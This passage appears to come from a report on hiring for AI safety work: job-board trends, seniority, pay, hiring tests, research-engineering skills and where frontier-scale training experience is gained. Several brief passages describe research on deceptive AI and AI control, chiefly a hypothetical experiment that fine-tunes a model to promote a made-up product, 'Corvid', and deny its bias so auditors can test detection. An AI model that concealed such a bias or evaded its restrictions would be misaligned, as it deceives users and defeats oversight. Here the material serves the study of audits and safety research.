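The tag limit can also hide how many skills a job combines. *Jobs* lists a UK AISI opening for someone to lead part of a red team, a group that attacks safety measures to find their weaknesses, with tags for research, management and information security. A red team leader presumably needs to understand code as well, but a fourth tag would have exceeded the usual three. The tags are least complete for jobs that need the most skills at once, which employers say are the hardest to fill.

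Even when a posting has both tags, they don't show what level of each skill the job requires. An opening for a brilliant experimenter who can write adequate code would have the same tags as one for a brilliant engineer who can follow a research plan.

### Growth and seniority

80,000 Hours' job board carried an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, an increase of 67 percent, according to its March 2025 article *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*. Nearly all the growth came during 2023, and the number then leveled off before reaching a record in January 2025. If the later count of 3,654 covers the same kinds of jobs, the average rose more slowly, to roughly 125 a month from January 2025 to early March 2026.

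80,000 Hours says it got better at finding jobs over the years, which accounts for some of the growth. Its priorities may also have affected the mix of skills. Demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023, around the time 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career rankings. Employers may have wanted more policy people, or staff at 80,000 Hours may have looked harder for those jobs.

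The board's rules are still changing. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The change came after the period the count covers and doesn't directly affect AI jobs, but it will make AI's share of the whole board jump in later counts, even if employers advertise the same jobs as before.

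Most jobs in the March 2025 figures were junior (one to four years of experience) or mid-career (five to nine years). Entry-level and senior jobs were less common. A later count, AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), seems to show the opposite. It took 69 openings directly from the hiring systems of eight organizations on June 17, 2026, and classed 46 percent as explicitly senior and only 6 percent, about four jobs, as open to people early in their careers.

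The two counts define seniority differently. On the 80,000 Hours board, "senior" means at least ten years of experience. The AIS Hiring Snapshot classes a job as senior if its title includes words such as "senior", "lead", "manager" or "founding" (*Method & limitations*, 2026). *Jobs* lists a METR opening for a senior research engineer or scientist as mid-career, but the snapshot's rule would class it as senior. The snapshot's list also includes "staff", so METR's "Member of Technical Staff" may count as senior too, unless the software makes an exception.

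The snapshot avoids one weakness of the 80,000 Hours count, because nobody picked out the most promising jobs, but it covers only 69 openings. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026) shows that 39 of them came from two organizations: 24 from Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, and 15 from the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit. METR contributed three. Redwood Research and several others were missing because their hiring pages were harder to collect automatically. A few new openings at Goodfire could noticeably change the result.

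The snapshot also combines technical and non-technical jobs. It counts both a chief of staff and a principal engineer as senior, so the 46 percent doesn't show how many senior engineers these organizations wanted. Only 11 openings gave a minimum number of years of experience. The median was four, which is consistent with the junior and mid-career jobs that dominated the 80,000 Hours board.

Neither count captures the shortage of experienced researchers who can supervise others, the one MATS's interviewees described most clearly. Of the 3,654 postings, 148 combine research with management, fewer than the 220 expected by chance. Among 349 postings with leadership titles such as "Head" or "Director", only 8.6 percent have the research tag. Unadvertised hiring is a more likely explanation than low demand for research managers. 80,000 Hours often hears from employers who would love to hire people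 with many years of experience but may not advertise those jobs publicly.

### Demand without evidence of a shortage

Jobs filled through private contacts could distort comparisons between skills as well as between levels of seniority. According to the interviews, employers relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. A research team probably knows many researchers it could approach directly, but few security engineers. If it advertises only its security jobs, security will look like the greater need in the count, even if the team hires two researchers for every security engineer.

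A survey reported in 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) gives some evidence of how much recruiting happens away from the board. Of the 91 organizations surveyed, 45 gave usable answers about where their best candidates came from. Applicants from the board made up about 20.8 percent of these candidates. Some of the others may have found the same vacancies on an employer's own site, so the figure doesn't show what share of jobs went unadvertised. 80,000 Hours also runs a headhunting service, which in late 2025 led hiring managers to contact 647 people they hadn't known about.

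The number of advertisements can also differ from the number of jobs. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a single "Research Engineer" listing might lead to one hire, ten or none. Employers may also post one job several times. The analyst who counted the 3,654 postings thought neither problem was likely to change the results much, but had no way to check. Broad listings for research engineers could easily lead to more hires each than listings for a specific security job. If so, the count understates demand for research engineers.

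Even a perfect count of jobs would not show which were hard to fill. The 80,000 Hours data count postings as they appear, so a job that stays open for a year counts once, while one that an employer fills and reopens every month counts 12 times. A skill that is easier to hire for can therefore have the higher count. A count of the jobs open on a given day has the opposite bias, because it is more likely to include jobs that stay open for a long time.

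Together, the two kinds of count could say something about scarcity. A basic result in the study of queues, Little's law, says that in a steady state

*L* = *λW*,

where *L* is the number of jobs open at any moment, *λ* is the number that open each month, and *W* is the average number of months each stays open. Suppose employers open ten research engineering jobs a month and fill each in one month, while they open one chip-security job a month and take ten months to fill it. Over a year the board would record 120 research engineering postings and 12 in chip security. A snapshot would find ten of each. Only by dividing the second kind of count by the first would anyone learn that the chip-security jobs take ten times as long to fill.

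The existing counts can't be combined this way, because the snapshot covers eight organizations and sorts jobs by seniority, while the 80,000 Hours data cover hundreds of organizations and sort jobs by skill. A proper comparison would require tracking the same employers and types of job over time, and recording whether each advertisement came down because the employer filled the job or gave up.

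## What job descriptions and hiring tests ask of research engineers

The text of a job advertisement gives a little more detail than a tag about how skilled an engineer the employer wants, and the hiring tests give more still. The written requirements for research engineers on AI safety teams are fairly modest. Most employers want solid software experience and some exposure to research, and few insist on publications or a fixed number of years of experience. Much of the selection happens later, when applicants are tested on their skills.

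### What the advertisements require

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) still combines engineer and scientist in one title. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* is a single job that covers both titles. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment* has only the engineer's title, but the team expects all its members to be strong in both research and engineering and to contribute to both.

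The table compares the Anthropic and OpenAI posts with two more lab posts, Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) and OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, and with posts at three research nonprofits or independent groups. Apollo Research's *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* is for work on models that hide their real aims from the people overseeing them. FAR.AI, which attacks models' safeguards and studies deception, has two levels, *Research Engineer* and *Senior Research Engineer*. Redwood Research's *Member of Technical Staff* includes work on AI control, which means keeping an AI system safe even if it tries to get around its restrictions. "Plus" marks something the employer prefers but doesn't require.

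| Job | Software | Distributed systems | Language models | Research record | Years | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment | Significant software, machine-learning or research engineering | Plus | Plus | Some work on empirical AI research; papers a plus | Depends on level | $350,000–500,000 |
| Google DeepMind, alignment | Software, or machine-learning engineering or research | Not listed | Training large models a plus | Experience working with research teams | 3 | $174,000–253,000, bonus, equity |
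| OpenAI, alignment | Excellent Python and machine-learning frameworks | Not listed | Strong hands-on work with large models | Empirical machine-learning research | Not listed | $250,000–445,000, equity |
| OpenAI, agent safety | Excellent technical execution | Infrastructure is one option | Strong intuition for frontier-model research | Not listed | Not listed | $380,000–500,000, equity |
| Apollo Research | Strong, in Python | Not listed | Reinforcement learning is one option | No formal background needed | Not listed | £100,000–200,000, equity |
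| FAR.AI, research engineer | Significant software or applied machine learning | Plus | Plus | Publications a plus | Not listed | $100,000–190,000 |
| FAR.AI, senior | Significant, plus mentoring | One of three specialties | One of three specialties | Not listed | Not listed | $150,000–250,000 |
| Redwood Research | Yes | Many AI agents in parallel | Yes | Not listed | 3 or more | Not listed |

These roles require less expertise in distributed systems, in which many machines split one task, than the word "infrastructure" might suggest. Anthropic lists experience with Kubernetes, software that assigns work across a cluster of machines, as optional. Redwood Research needs people who can run many AI agents at once, each in its own isolated software environment, but describes the scale of its machine-learning experiments as moderate. Both roles call for someone who can keep a few hundred processes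 running and get results they can trust, which is a different specialty from managing training runs on thousands of chips.

Papers count for less than practical research experience. Google DeepMind's Risk Assessment team requires extensive research experience, but accepts a doctorate or other evidence of it. OpenAI doesn't require previous work on safety, and its agent safety team welcomes people who have only recently decided that the subject matters.

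In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) write that researchers on their team, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, must be fairly skilled engineers, but that applicants for its more engineering-focused jobs needn't be experienced researchers. The team therefore has fewer openings for an excellent experimenter who codes badly than for an excellent engineer who is new to research.

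### What the pay shows

FAR.AI and Apollo Research pay far less than Anthropic and OpenAI. FAR.AI's senior range ends at $250,000, where OpenAI's alignment range begins. In London, Apollo Research pays at most £200,000, which is £50,000 less than the minimum Anthropic offered for alignment work there in February 2026. Not every nonprofit pays so much less. One copy of METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* job description gives a range of $250,000 to $450,000, about the same as OpenAI's alignment job. So when a lower-paying employer struggles to hire research engineers, the cause may be its pay rather than a shortage of engineers.

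Google DeepMind's advertised range covers only base salary, which makes it look like an exception among the labs. The target bonus of 15 percent raises the range to about $200,000 to $291,000. Staff also receive shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, but the advertisement doesn't give their value.

Anthropic offered $315,000 to $340,000 for its San Francisco alignment job in a January 2026 copy of the advertisement. By the end of June, the minimum had risen by 11 percent and the maximum by 47 percent, while the listed skills stayed the same. Fierce competition for these people would explain the increase, but so would a decision to use one advertisement for several levels of seniority. The second explanation is quite likely, because the maximum rose so much more than the minimum.

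### From application to offer

Applicants to Farquhar and Shah's team send a CV and a short note on why they would fit. Those who pass take a brief screening interview, which the team designed so that heavy practice doesn't help. A fairly small number go on to about four longer interviews, and a very small number reach a final round that matches them with a team. The process usually takes at least a couple of months.

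Besides technical skill, the team looks for people who take seriously the idea that human-level AI could come soon and threaten humanity, which it finds hard to judge from a CV. An excellent engineer may fail at that stage, so a high rejection rate there doesn't prove that excellent engineers are rare.

FAR.AI gives applicants a 72-minute programming test, then a short call, two one-hour interviews and a paid work trial of one to two weeks. A later version of its *Research Engineer* advertisement limits the trial to a week. Apollo Research has a screening interview, a take-home test of about two and a half hours, three technical interviews and a conversation with the chief executive.

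A short coding test measures how quickly and correctly someone solves a small problem that someone else has defined. This is useful when hundreds of people apply, but it doesn't test whether they can decide what to build, navigate somebody else's code, or notice when a result is too good to be true. yams and colleagues found that only a few of the people MATS interviewed in 2024 thought CodeSignal scores would predict how well a person reasons about AI safety in general.

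Apollo Research and Google DeepMind's safety team do not use LeetCode-style questions, the short algorithm puzzles that many technology companies set. Apollo keeps its technical interviews close to the job and advises applicants to prepare by building tests of AI agents. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does set puzzles, but they resemble the work: applicants for its theoretical research get three hours of mathematics and computer science problems.

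*Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, by Tristan Hume, is the most detailed account of what a longer test can do. Hume leads performance optimization at Anthropic. His team makes models run faster rather than working on safety, but it also has to find rare engineers among many applicants. Candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated AI chip, working in their own editor with nobody watching. Hume avoided problems that depend on a single insight and made the task deep enough that even strong candidates couldn't finish it.

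About 1,000 people took Anthropic's hiring test over a year and a half, and dozens of them now work there. One early candidate scored far above the rest, and soon after he started he found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree, and Anthropic felt confident hiring them despite thin CVs because of their scores. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the test identifies good engineers, because Anthropic never saw how the people it rejected would have done. It might have rejected equally good engineers who work slowly.

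Anthropic's own models then made the test ineffective. By May 2025, more than half the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Hume wrote a harder, two-hour version, but Claude Opus 4.5 passed it in under an hour and matched the best human score within two. His third version uses strange puzzles in a tiny, made-up programming language. Early scores match the quality of candidates' past work, but the puzzles resemble the job much less than the earlier tests did.

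Hume's engineers now spend their time on hard debugging, designing systems, and working out how to check that those systems are correct. He says these are difficult to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background. Google DeepMind's safety team has responded to the same change by allowing unlimited use of coding agents in its engineering interviews. Farquhar and Shah expect that most applicants who choose not to use one will fail.

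A work trial gives the employer more time than Hume's test does. FAR.AI's trial lasts one to two weeks, which at 40 hours a week is 33 to 67 times as long as FAR.AI's programming test. That is enough time for an experiment to go wrong and for the candidate to notice. The trial also drives some people away, especially those who already have jobs, and FAR.AI says it may find another way to test them. METR's trials typically last about two days. Both are short compared with the three months that some employers in the MATS interviews still found too short.

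### How an engineering choice changes a finding

Anthropic's list of typical projects for its alignment engineers includes training language models to subvert the company's safety techniques, then measuring how well they succeed. A hypothetical experiment of this kind shows why employers want the person who runs the code to understand the research question.

Suppose a team wants to know whether an audit can find a behavior that a model has learned to hide. The team fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a small set of examples) to recommend a made-up database product, Corvid, whenever a user asks for technical advice, and to deny favoring any product when asked. Auditors who have never heard of Corvid then question the model. They also question a copy without the fine-tuning, so the team can count false alarms. The result is the share of audits that uncover the bias.

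**Preparing the data.** The team writes 10,000 example conversations, half with a recommendation and half with a denial. The denials come at the end of long conversations, so most are lost when the data-preparation software cuts every conversation off at a fixed length. Nothing crashes and the training curves look normal, but the model learns to push Corvid without learning to hide it. When an auditor asks whether it prefers any product, it names Corvid. The team finds that 90 percent of audits succeed and concludes that audits work on models with something to hide, although this model was hiding nothing. Reading 20 examples exactly as the model received them would expose the bug in minutes, but someone has to be suspicious enough of the good result to look.

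**Choosing the batch size.** The batch size is the number of examples a model processes before each adjustment to its weights. With *n* examples, *E* passes through them and a batch size of *B*, the number of adjustments is

*En* / *B*.

One pass through 10,000 examples gives 1,000 adjustments with a batch size of 10, but only 20 with a batch size of 500. An engineer who wants to keep expensive chips busy will prefer the bigger batch. If nothing else changes, 20 adjustments may barely teach the behavior, and the model might recommend Corvid in 5 percent of relevant conversations instead of 90 percent. The auditors find nothing, and the team wrongly reports that the model concealed its bias well, when it had little bias to conceal. The team can prevent this by making each adjustment larger or training for longer, and by confirming before the audit that the behavior has reached a set strength.

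**Deciding which runs to stop.** The team trains eight versions of the model, identical except for random variation. Halfway through, four of them are producing clumsy denials, so the engineer stops those runs to save money. Suppose the auditors would have caught all four, and they catch two of the remaining four. The team reports a detection rate of 50 percent, when it would have been 75 percent with all eight models. Dropping the four runs made the audit look worse because they were the easy cases. Stopping a run because a machine failed would have done little harm. The engineer's decision could still be right if the team only cares about models that hide things well and says so in its report.

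**Setting the sampling.** When a language model writes, a setting called temperature controls how much chance goes into each word. At temperature zero, the model nearly always picks the likeliest word, so an auditor who asks one question 100 times gets much the same answer 100 times. Suppose that at a higher temperature the model lets its preference slip in 2 percent of answers, independently each time. The probability of at least one slip in *n* answers is

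1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ,

or about 18 percent for 10 answers and 87 percent for 100. At temperature zero the auditor would probably never see a slip, because a denial is the likeliest answer. Two teams could test the same model with the same questions and reach opposite conclusions because their software had different default settings.

None of these mistakes produces an error message. An engineer who doesn't know what the result should look like can miss them because the run finished, and so can a researcher who never reads the code, because the percentage is believable. The two can catch such mistakes together, but each has to know enough about the other's work to ask the right questions, and asking them takes time. OpenAI wants both "quantitative taste" and excellent engineering from its alignment researchers, and an experiment like this one requires both.

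### Why few people have both

Research engineers are scarce partly because the job requires both engineering and research skill, a combination that can be rare even if neither skill is especially rare. If one applicant in ten meets the engineering standard, one in ten meets the research standard, and the two skills are unrelated, only one in a hundred meets both. If a third requirement, such as a strong concern about AI risk, rules out half of those, one in two hundred is left.

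The skills may also be negatively correlated, because people usually learn them in different careers. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026) requires at least five years of software development, three years of testing, maintaining or launching products, and one year of software design. For Google DeepMind's Risk Assessment job, the team wants extensive research on deep learning and counts publications at major conferences as an advantage. Somebody who spent their twenties either on a doctorate or at a software company would struggle to qualify for both jobs.

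BlueDot's composite profiles of the people safety organizations want to hire show the same division. The engineer has shipped good code at a big technology company or a fast-moving start-up. The research lead has published, knows which methods to use, and has a strong professional network.

Academic research and software engineering also reward habits that get in the way of each other. Doctoral students get credit for papers, and the code behind a paper often has to work only until publication. A student who spends six months making a lab's shared software reliable may have nothing to put on a CV. Software companies have good reason to reward engineers whose systems don't fail, which discourages engineers from writing ten rough experiments and throwing nine away. This account is based on how the two careers generally work, not on data about applicants for safety jobs, but it fits what MATS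 heard. According to yams and colleagues, universities, labs and short courses train plenty of capable experimenters, but not always with the right balance of research ability and coding speed. Even a good experimenter from outside the field can need six months or more of further study.

If six months is enough, many people could acquire the combination, even though few applicants have it. FAR.AI seems to hire on that basis. It invites software engineers who are changing fields to apply for its research engineer posts, expects them to spend some working time studying machine learning, and aims to develop their research judgment through regular project meetings.

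### Dividing the work

A team can divide the skills it needs among its members. Apollo Research lists six strengths, from fast experimentation to mathematical analysis, and expects a successful candidate to excel at one or several of them. FAR.AI asks each senior engineer for one of three specialties: machine learning, high-performance computing or technical leadership. It needs people who can train large models for its work on detecting deception, and people who know computing clusters for its effort to speed up everyone's research.

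Some employers go further and create separate jobs. In a recruiting post from around the end of 2025, Apollo Research advertised for researchers, for engineers to regularly test the labs' models, and for software engineers to build internal tools. It said those tools had let its research grow and greatly sped up its tests. FAR.AI's *Infrastructure Engineer* designs the cluster and helps research teams with unusual requirements, so that the researchers don't have to. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's safety team planned to hire mainly engineers first and a more even mix later in the year, which suggests it was balancing skills across the team.

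These arrangements weaken the claim that safety research depends on finding people who can do everything, but they don't show how well dividing the work succeeds. Apollo's praise for its tools comes from a job advertisement for the people who build them, and neither organization has compared a divided team with a team of all-rounders. Dividing the work also takes enough money and staff for several specialists, which a group of five may not have.

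How much a team can divide its work depends on the kind of mistake it needs to prevent. In the Corvid experiment, a software engineer who knew nothing about audits could write a check that warns whenever the data software cuts off a conversation, which would also help every later project. The same engineer could make the testing software record the temperature with each result. Deciding which of the eight runs to stop is harder to delegate because it depends on what the team is trying to learn. FAR.AI employs infrastructure specialists but still expects everyone on a project, including research engineers, to help shape the research direction.

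## Where experience of training frontier models can be gained

Most safety teams' job advertisements treat experience with large clusters as optional. Frontier-scale training is a separate skill, which involves keeping thousands of chips or more working together for weeks or months. Engineers mostly learn it by working on a frontier training run, which few organizations can afford. How badly AI safety lacks engineers with this skill depends on how many safety questions need them and how much an outsider can learn without joining a frontier lab.

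### What small runs don't teach

A frontier model is too big for one chip. The largest Llama 3 model, which Meta described in unusual detail in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, and each of Meta's chips had 80 gigabytes of memory. Training needs far more memory than the weights alone, because the optimizer, which calculates how to adjust each weight, stores data of its own. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts this data at six times the size of the weights. Together, the weights and optimizer data take up about 5,700 gigabytes, enough to fill 71 chips before the model processes any text.

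Someone who has only trained models that fit on one machine has never had to decide how to divide the work among thousands of chips. Meta's engineers divided each large table of weights among 8 chips, divided the model's layers into 16 successive stages, and ran 128 of the resulting groups in parallel on different text, for a total of 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips. For very long texts, they also split the text 16 ways and cut the number of parallel groups to 8. Chips that share a table exchange results constantly, so they have to be in the same server, where connections are fastest.

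Software that works on a few machines can also fail on 60. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) describes a Korean cluster of 63 machines with eight chips each. Loading data at the start of a run should have taken minutes but took more than eight hours, although tests on two to four machines had shown no problem. The training program was supposed to read large files from start to finish, but its requests reached the storage system as small, scattered reads, and 60 machines sending them at once overwhelmed the service that keeps track of files. Engineers from five companies had to compare their logs to find the cause, and then got the start-up time below eight minutes. Lablup makes cluster software and has an interest in stressing how hard such problems are, but the model's developers reported the same bottleneck.

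Another problem is the loss spike. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. It should fall gradually during training, but in some large runs it suddenly jumps. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had spikes while training a model with 1.6 trillion weights, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Going back to an earlier saved copy of the model helped only for a while. The engineers traced the spikes to extreme values in the layers that send each piece of text to a few of several hundred specialized sub-networks. They stopped the spikes by capping the extreme values and using a slightly older copy of the weights to choose the sub-networks, but they say they don't fully understand why this works. Meta saw few spikes while training Llama 3 and never had to intervene, so even someone who has worked on a frontier run may never have dealt with one.

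People outside frontier labs can produce loss spikes on purpose. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) studies them in models of 162 million and 1.4 billion weights. Skipping as little as 0.2 percent of the training text removed the major spikes but left the model worse trained overall. Several mechanisms can cause spikes in small models, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists as an open question which of them cause spikes in large runs.

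Small trials can also mislead about data. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which released a family of six models with *K2-Horizon* (2026), chose its mix of web pages, code and mathematics by predicting how each mix would score at full size, rather than just taking the mix that won the small trials. The chosen mix was heavy in web text. Preparing the data is also a large engineering project. DeepSeek's collection contains more than 32 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the K2 Team's published training data fills 21.6 terabytes.

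In the later stages of training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. DeepSeek runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once, each an isolated computer environment for the model to work in. Its engineers point out that restarting an answer from scratch after a machine fails partway through is an easy mistake to make. Short answers are more likely to finish before the next interruption, so the model gradually learns to write shorter ones.

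Suppose half of a model's answers take 1 minute and half take 10, and every minute there is a 5 percent chance of an interruption. A short answer then finishes 95 percent of the time and a long one 60 percent of the time. If the system discards interrupted answers and draws new ones, the share of long answers falls from 50 percent to

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95),

or about 39 percent. A safety researcher who noticed that the model had begun to reason more briefly might look for an explanation in the rewards, when the cause was a restart rule. DeepSeek avoids the error by recording each token as the model writes it and continuing from there.

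### A failure every three hours

Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, or one every 3.1 hours. Faulty chips and chip memory caused 220 of these, and software bugs caused 54. Wan and colleagues report a hardware failure every 2.78 hours for the same run, but that figure matches the rate for all 466 interruptions, including 47 that Meta had planned.

If every chip is equally likely to fail and one failure stops the whole run, the time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of chips. When *N* chips fail every *T* hours, *n* chips fail every

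*TN* / *n*

hours. For a single machine with 8 chips, this is 3.1 × 16,384 / 8, or about 6,300 hours, which is 264 days. A week-long experiment on that machine has a 97 percent chance of finishing undisturbed. At 100,000 chips, the same formula gives a failure every half hour.

The calculation assumes that Meta used all 16,384 chips throughout, though Meta wrote "up to" that many in its paper. It also assumes that every kind of failure grows with the number of chips, which may not be true of software bugs. Data from two other clusters give a sense of how much the failure rate varies. Lablup's cluster had 17 failures in 55 days, and *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figure for jobs on 1,024 chips.

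| Cluster | Chips | Time between failures | Same rate on 8 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 264 days |
| Lablup | 504 | 78 hours | 204 days |
| Meta, 1,024-chip jobs | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 42 days |

Even at the worst of these rates, someone with one machine would see a failure every six weeks and could deal with it by hand.

Practices that work on a medium-sized cluster can fail badly on a large one. Lablup's cluster saved a copy of the model about every 2.2 hours and needed about half an hour to reload it, so a failure halfway between two copies lost about 1.6 hours. With a failure every 78 hours, that wastes 2 percent of the time, but with one every 3.1 hours it would waste about half. Meta spent more than 90 percent of Llama 3's training time on useful work, and ByteDance's engineers built a system that saves a copy after every training step with less than 0.9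 percent overhead.

Working out what failed can be harder than restarting. Over one month, engineers traced 62 crashes with the same memory error in ByteDance's jobs on more than 2,000 chips. The users' own code had caused 41 of them and the infrastructure 21. Some faulty chips occasionally calculate wrongly without giving an error. In one such case, ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the machines responsible. Engineers also interrupt runs deliberately. A production run on 1,000 chips restarted 28 times in ten days, partly because engineers kept changing the code to make it faster.

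Working at a lab doesn't guarantee this experience. Only three of the interruptions to Llama 3's training needed significant manual work, because Meta's automation handled the rest. The engineers who built that automation presumably learned a lot about failures, but a researcher whose runs restart automatically could spend years at a lab without learning why they stopped.

### Putting safety methods into production

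Experience of changing a model that millions of people use may be the hardest to get outside frontier labs. Employers told MATS that this implementation work can't be studied elsewhere. Each safety change must preserve the model's instruction-following, coding and factual accuracy while other teams are changing the same model.

An example with invented figures shows why this is difficult. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and the model wrongly helps with 40 of them. A new training method cuts that to 10, but the model now refuses 3 percent of harmless requests instead of 1 percent. The method prevents 30 harmful answers and adds almost 20,000 refusals of harmless requests. This is probably worth it if the 30 answers would have helped someone build a weapon, but it isn't if they were rude jokes. The engineer has to find a version of the method that keeps most of the benefit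 with far fewer refusals, then check it again after another team changes the model.

People outside frontier labs can study some of the problems that arise in training large models. The K2 Team trained separate versions of its largest model for five areas, one of which combined following instructions with knowing when not to answer. Merging them into one model took minutes and kept most of each version's gains. The team then trained the merged model further to fix weaknesses found in testing. The code and saved copies are public, so an outsider can study whether learned caution survives merging and how much that caution weakens other skills. Outsiders still lack a lab's private code, real users, and colleagues with competing demands.

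Labs mostly hire internally for production safety jobs, which require senior software skills that usually take years in industry to acquire. MATS heard that labs might consider people from fellowships who have specific expertise, such as evaluating language models, for safety research jobs instead. An outsider's most realistic way into production safety is therefore probably to join a lab as an ordinary engineer and move across later. That means spending some years making models more capable, which some people who worry about AI risk will refuse to do.

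Internal hiring alone doesn't prove a shortage, since a lab with plenty of suitable engineers may see no reason to advertise. Either way, nonprofits and government institutes have difficulty hiring people with experience of training frontier models, because nearly all of them already work for labs that pay more. There seem to be no public figures on how many people move between labs, institutes and nonprofits, or how many of them have trained a frontier model. Without those figures, nobody can say whether labs train people for the rest of the field or mostly keep them.

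### What outsiders can learn

People outside frontier labs can gain some experience by working on large open-weight models, which anyone can download. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes adjusting all 284 billion weights of the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model on 128 Huawei chips. This kind of work involves splitting a model across machines, but it gives little experience of dealing with failures. The run finished all 800 steps without skipping any, and at the failure rate of Llama 3's training, 128 chips would have a failure only about once every 16 days.

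Fully open projects also publish their training data, code and records. K2-Horizon, whose models have up to 375 billion weights, includes 380 copies saved at different points in training, logs of 58 training runs and the reinforcement learning software. *Olmo 3* (2025), whose training code is also open, reports running chips at 41 to 43 percent of their theoretical speed, compared with 38 to 43 percent for Meta's Llama 3. The comparison somewhat favors Olmo 3, because its largest model, with 32 billion weights, is much easier to spread over chips. Marin, another open project, was training a model with 535 billion weights in October 2026, according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026).

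Someone has to join one of these projects to practice deciding whether to stop a failing run, though reading the logs afterwards is still useful. There aren't many such projects. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which documents a Swiss-led open model, reports that fully open models are becoming rarer as costs rise and that they still trail other open-weight models. In the K2 Team's own results, its largest model ranks first or second against four other open-weight models on most agent and coding tests.

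Open-source software may also differ from what large developers use. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) compares seven open-source systems for reinforcement learning with 13 reports on open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters. Of the methods widely included in the open-source systems, the most frequently reported appears in only three of the 13 reports. Developers may have used more of these methods than they reported, but outsiders would still not know which ones.

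Rented services give researchers access to large models. Tinker, from the start-up Thinking Machines, lets them fine-tune open-weight models without managing the infrastructure, as The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* explains. By December 2025 it supported Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Research grants start at $5,000, according to Thinking Machines' *Tinker* announcement, and a news summary, *Thinking Machines Launches Tinker; Periodic Labs Raises $300M*, names Redwood Research among the early users. Tinker keeps costs down by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. A safety researcher can use it to test an idea on a very large model but won't learn about clusters, so it doesn't suit those who want that experience.

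Public computing centers offer experience closer to frontier training. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training on a new cluster where hardware kept failing and staff had to resubmit the job by hand each time. The center expected its largest model, with 40 billion weights, to take about 215 days to train. *AI in the EGI e-infrastructure* (2026) describes a project, running from September 2026 to August 2029, that offers European researchers training in how to use national computing centers. Such a course can teach someone to run jobs on a big shared machine, but few students will get a large part of it to themselves for months.

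### Which safety questions need frontier-scale experience

The table sorts some typical safety questions by what someone would have to do to answer them. The sorting is a matter of judgment, and the middle rows are debatable.

| Safety question | Frontier-scale experience | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Can an audit find a behavior that a model hides? | Not needed | Fine-tuning an existing model |
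| Can monitoring stop an AI agent from evading its restrictions? | Not needed | Running many agents at once |
| When in training does a harmful tendency appear? | Not needed if saved copies exist | Copies from an open project |
| Does removing dangerous text from the training data make a model safer? | Helpful | Training models from scratch |
| Does reinforcement learning in many environments teach a model to cheat? | Helpful, and needed at the largest scale | Many environments and a lot of computing |
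| Does a safety method work in a lab's next model without weakening its other skills? | Needed | The lab's model, code and users |
| Did a fault during training change how a frontier model behaves? | Needed | Full logs and someone who can read them |

Much of the work that safety teams advertise falls in the top rows of the table, which would explain why so few teams require experience with distributed systems. Frontier-scale experience can be very rare without delaying most safety research.

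Small-scale research on data and reinforcement learning has the same weakness as research on loss spikes. A small experiment can show that something happens and how, but not that it happens for the same reason in a model a hundred times larger. If cheating appears only after training in hundreds of thousands of sandboxes, an outside team with a few dozen may conclude there is nothing to worry about. Outsiders can partly overcome this limit by studying large models that others have trained, if the developers release copies from before and after the relevant stage of training.

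The last question matters most for anyone who checks a lab's account of its own training. An outside auditor has to recognize a restart rule that shortens the model's reasoning, or a loss spike that someone fixed by skipping part of the data, but doesn't have to keep 16,000 chips running. An independent evaluator might need only one or two people who can recognize such changes, and would probably have to hire them from a lab.

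## Staffing records of government institutes and independent evaluators

METR has hired Joe Benton from Anthropic and Josh Engels from Google DeepMind, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*. Even so, it comes closer than most AI safety employers to showing a shortage in the strict sense, because its chief executive says it has money for more researchers but can't find them. Knowing what evaluation engineers do, and how much of that work there is, would help show whether they are among the people METR lacks.

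### From an idea for a task to a published score

Evaluation engineers start by inventing a task. If METR wants to know whether a model could speed up AI research, an engineer might give the model a small training run that performs worse than an earlier one and ask it to find and fix the fault. The task has to take a skilled person a long time, and different graders should agree on the score. People still have to invent these tasks. When METR asked AI models to design evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

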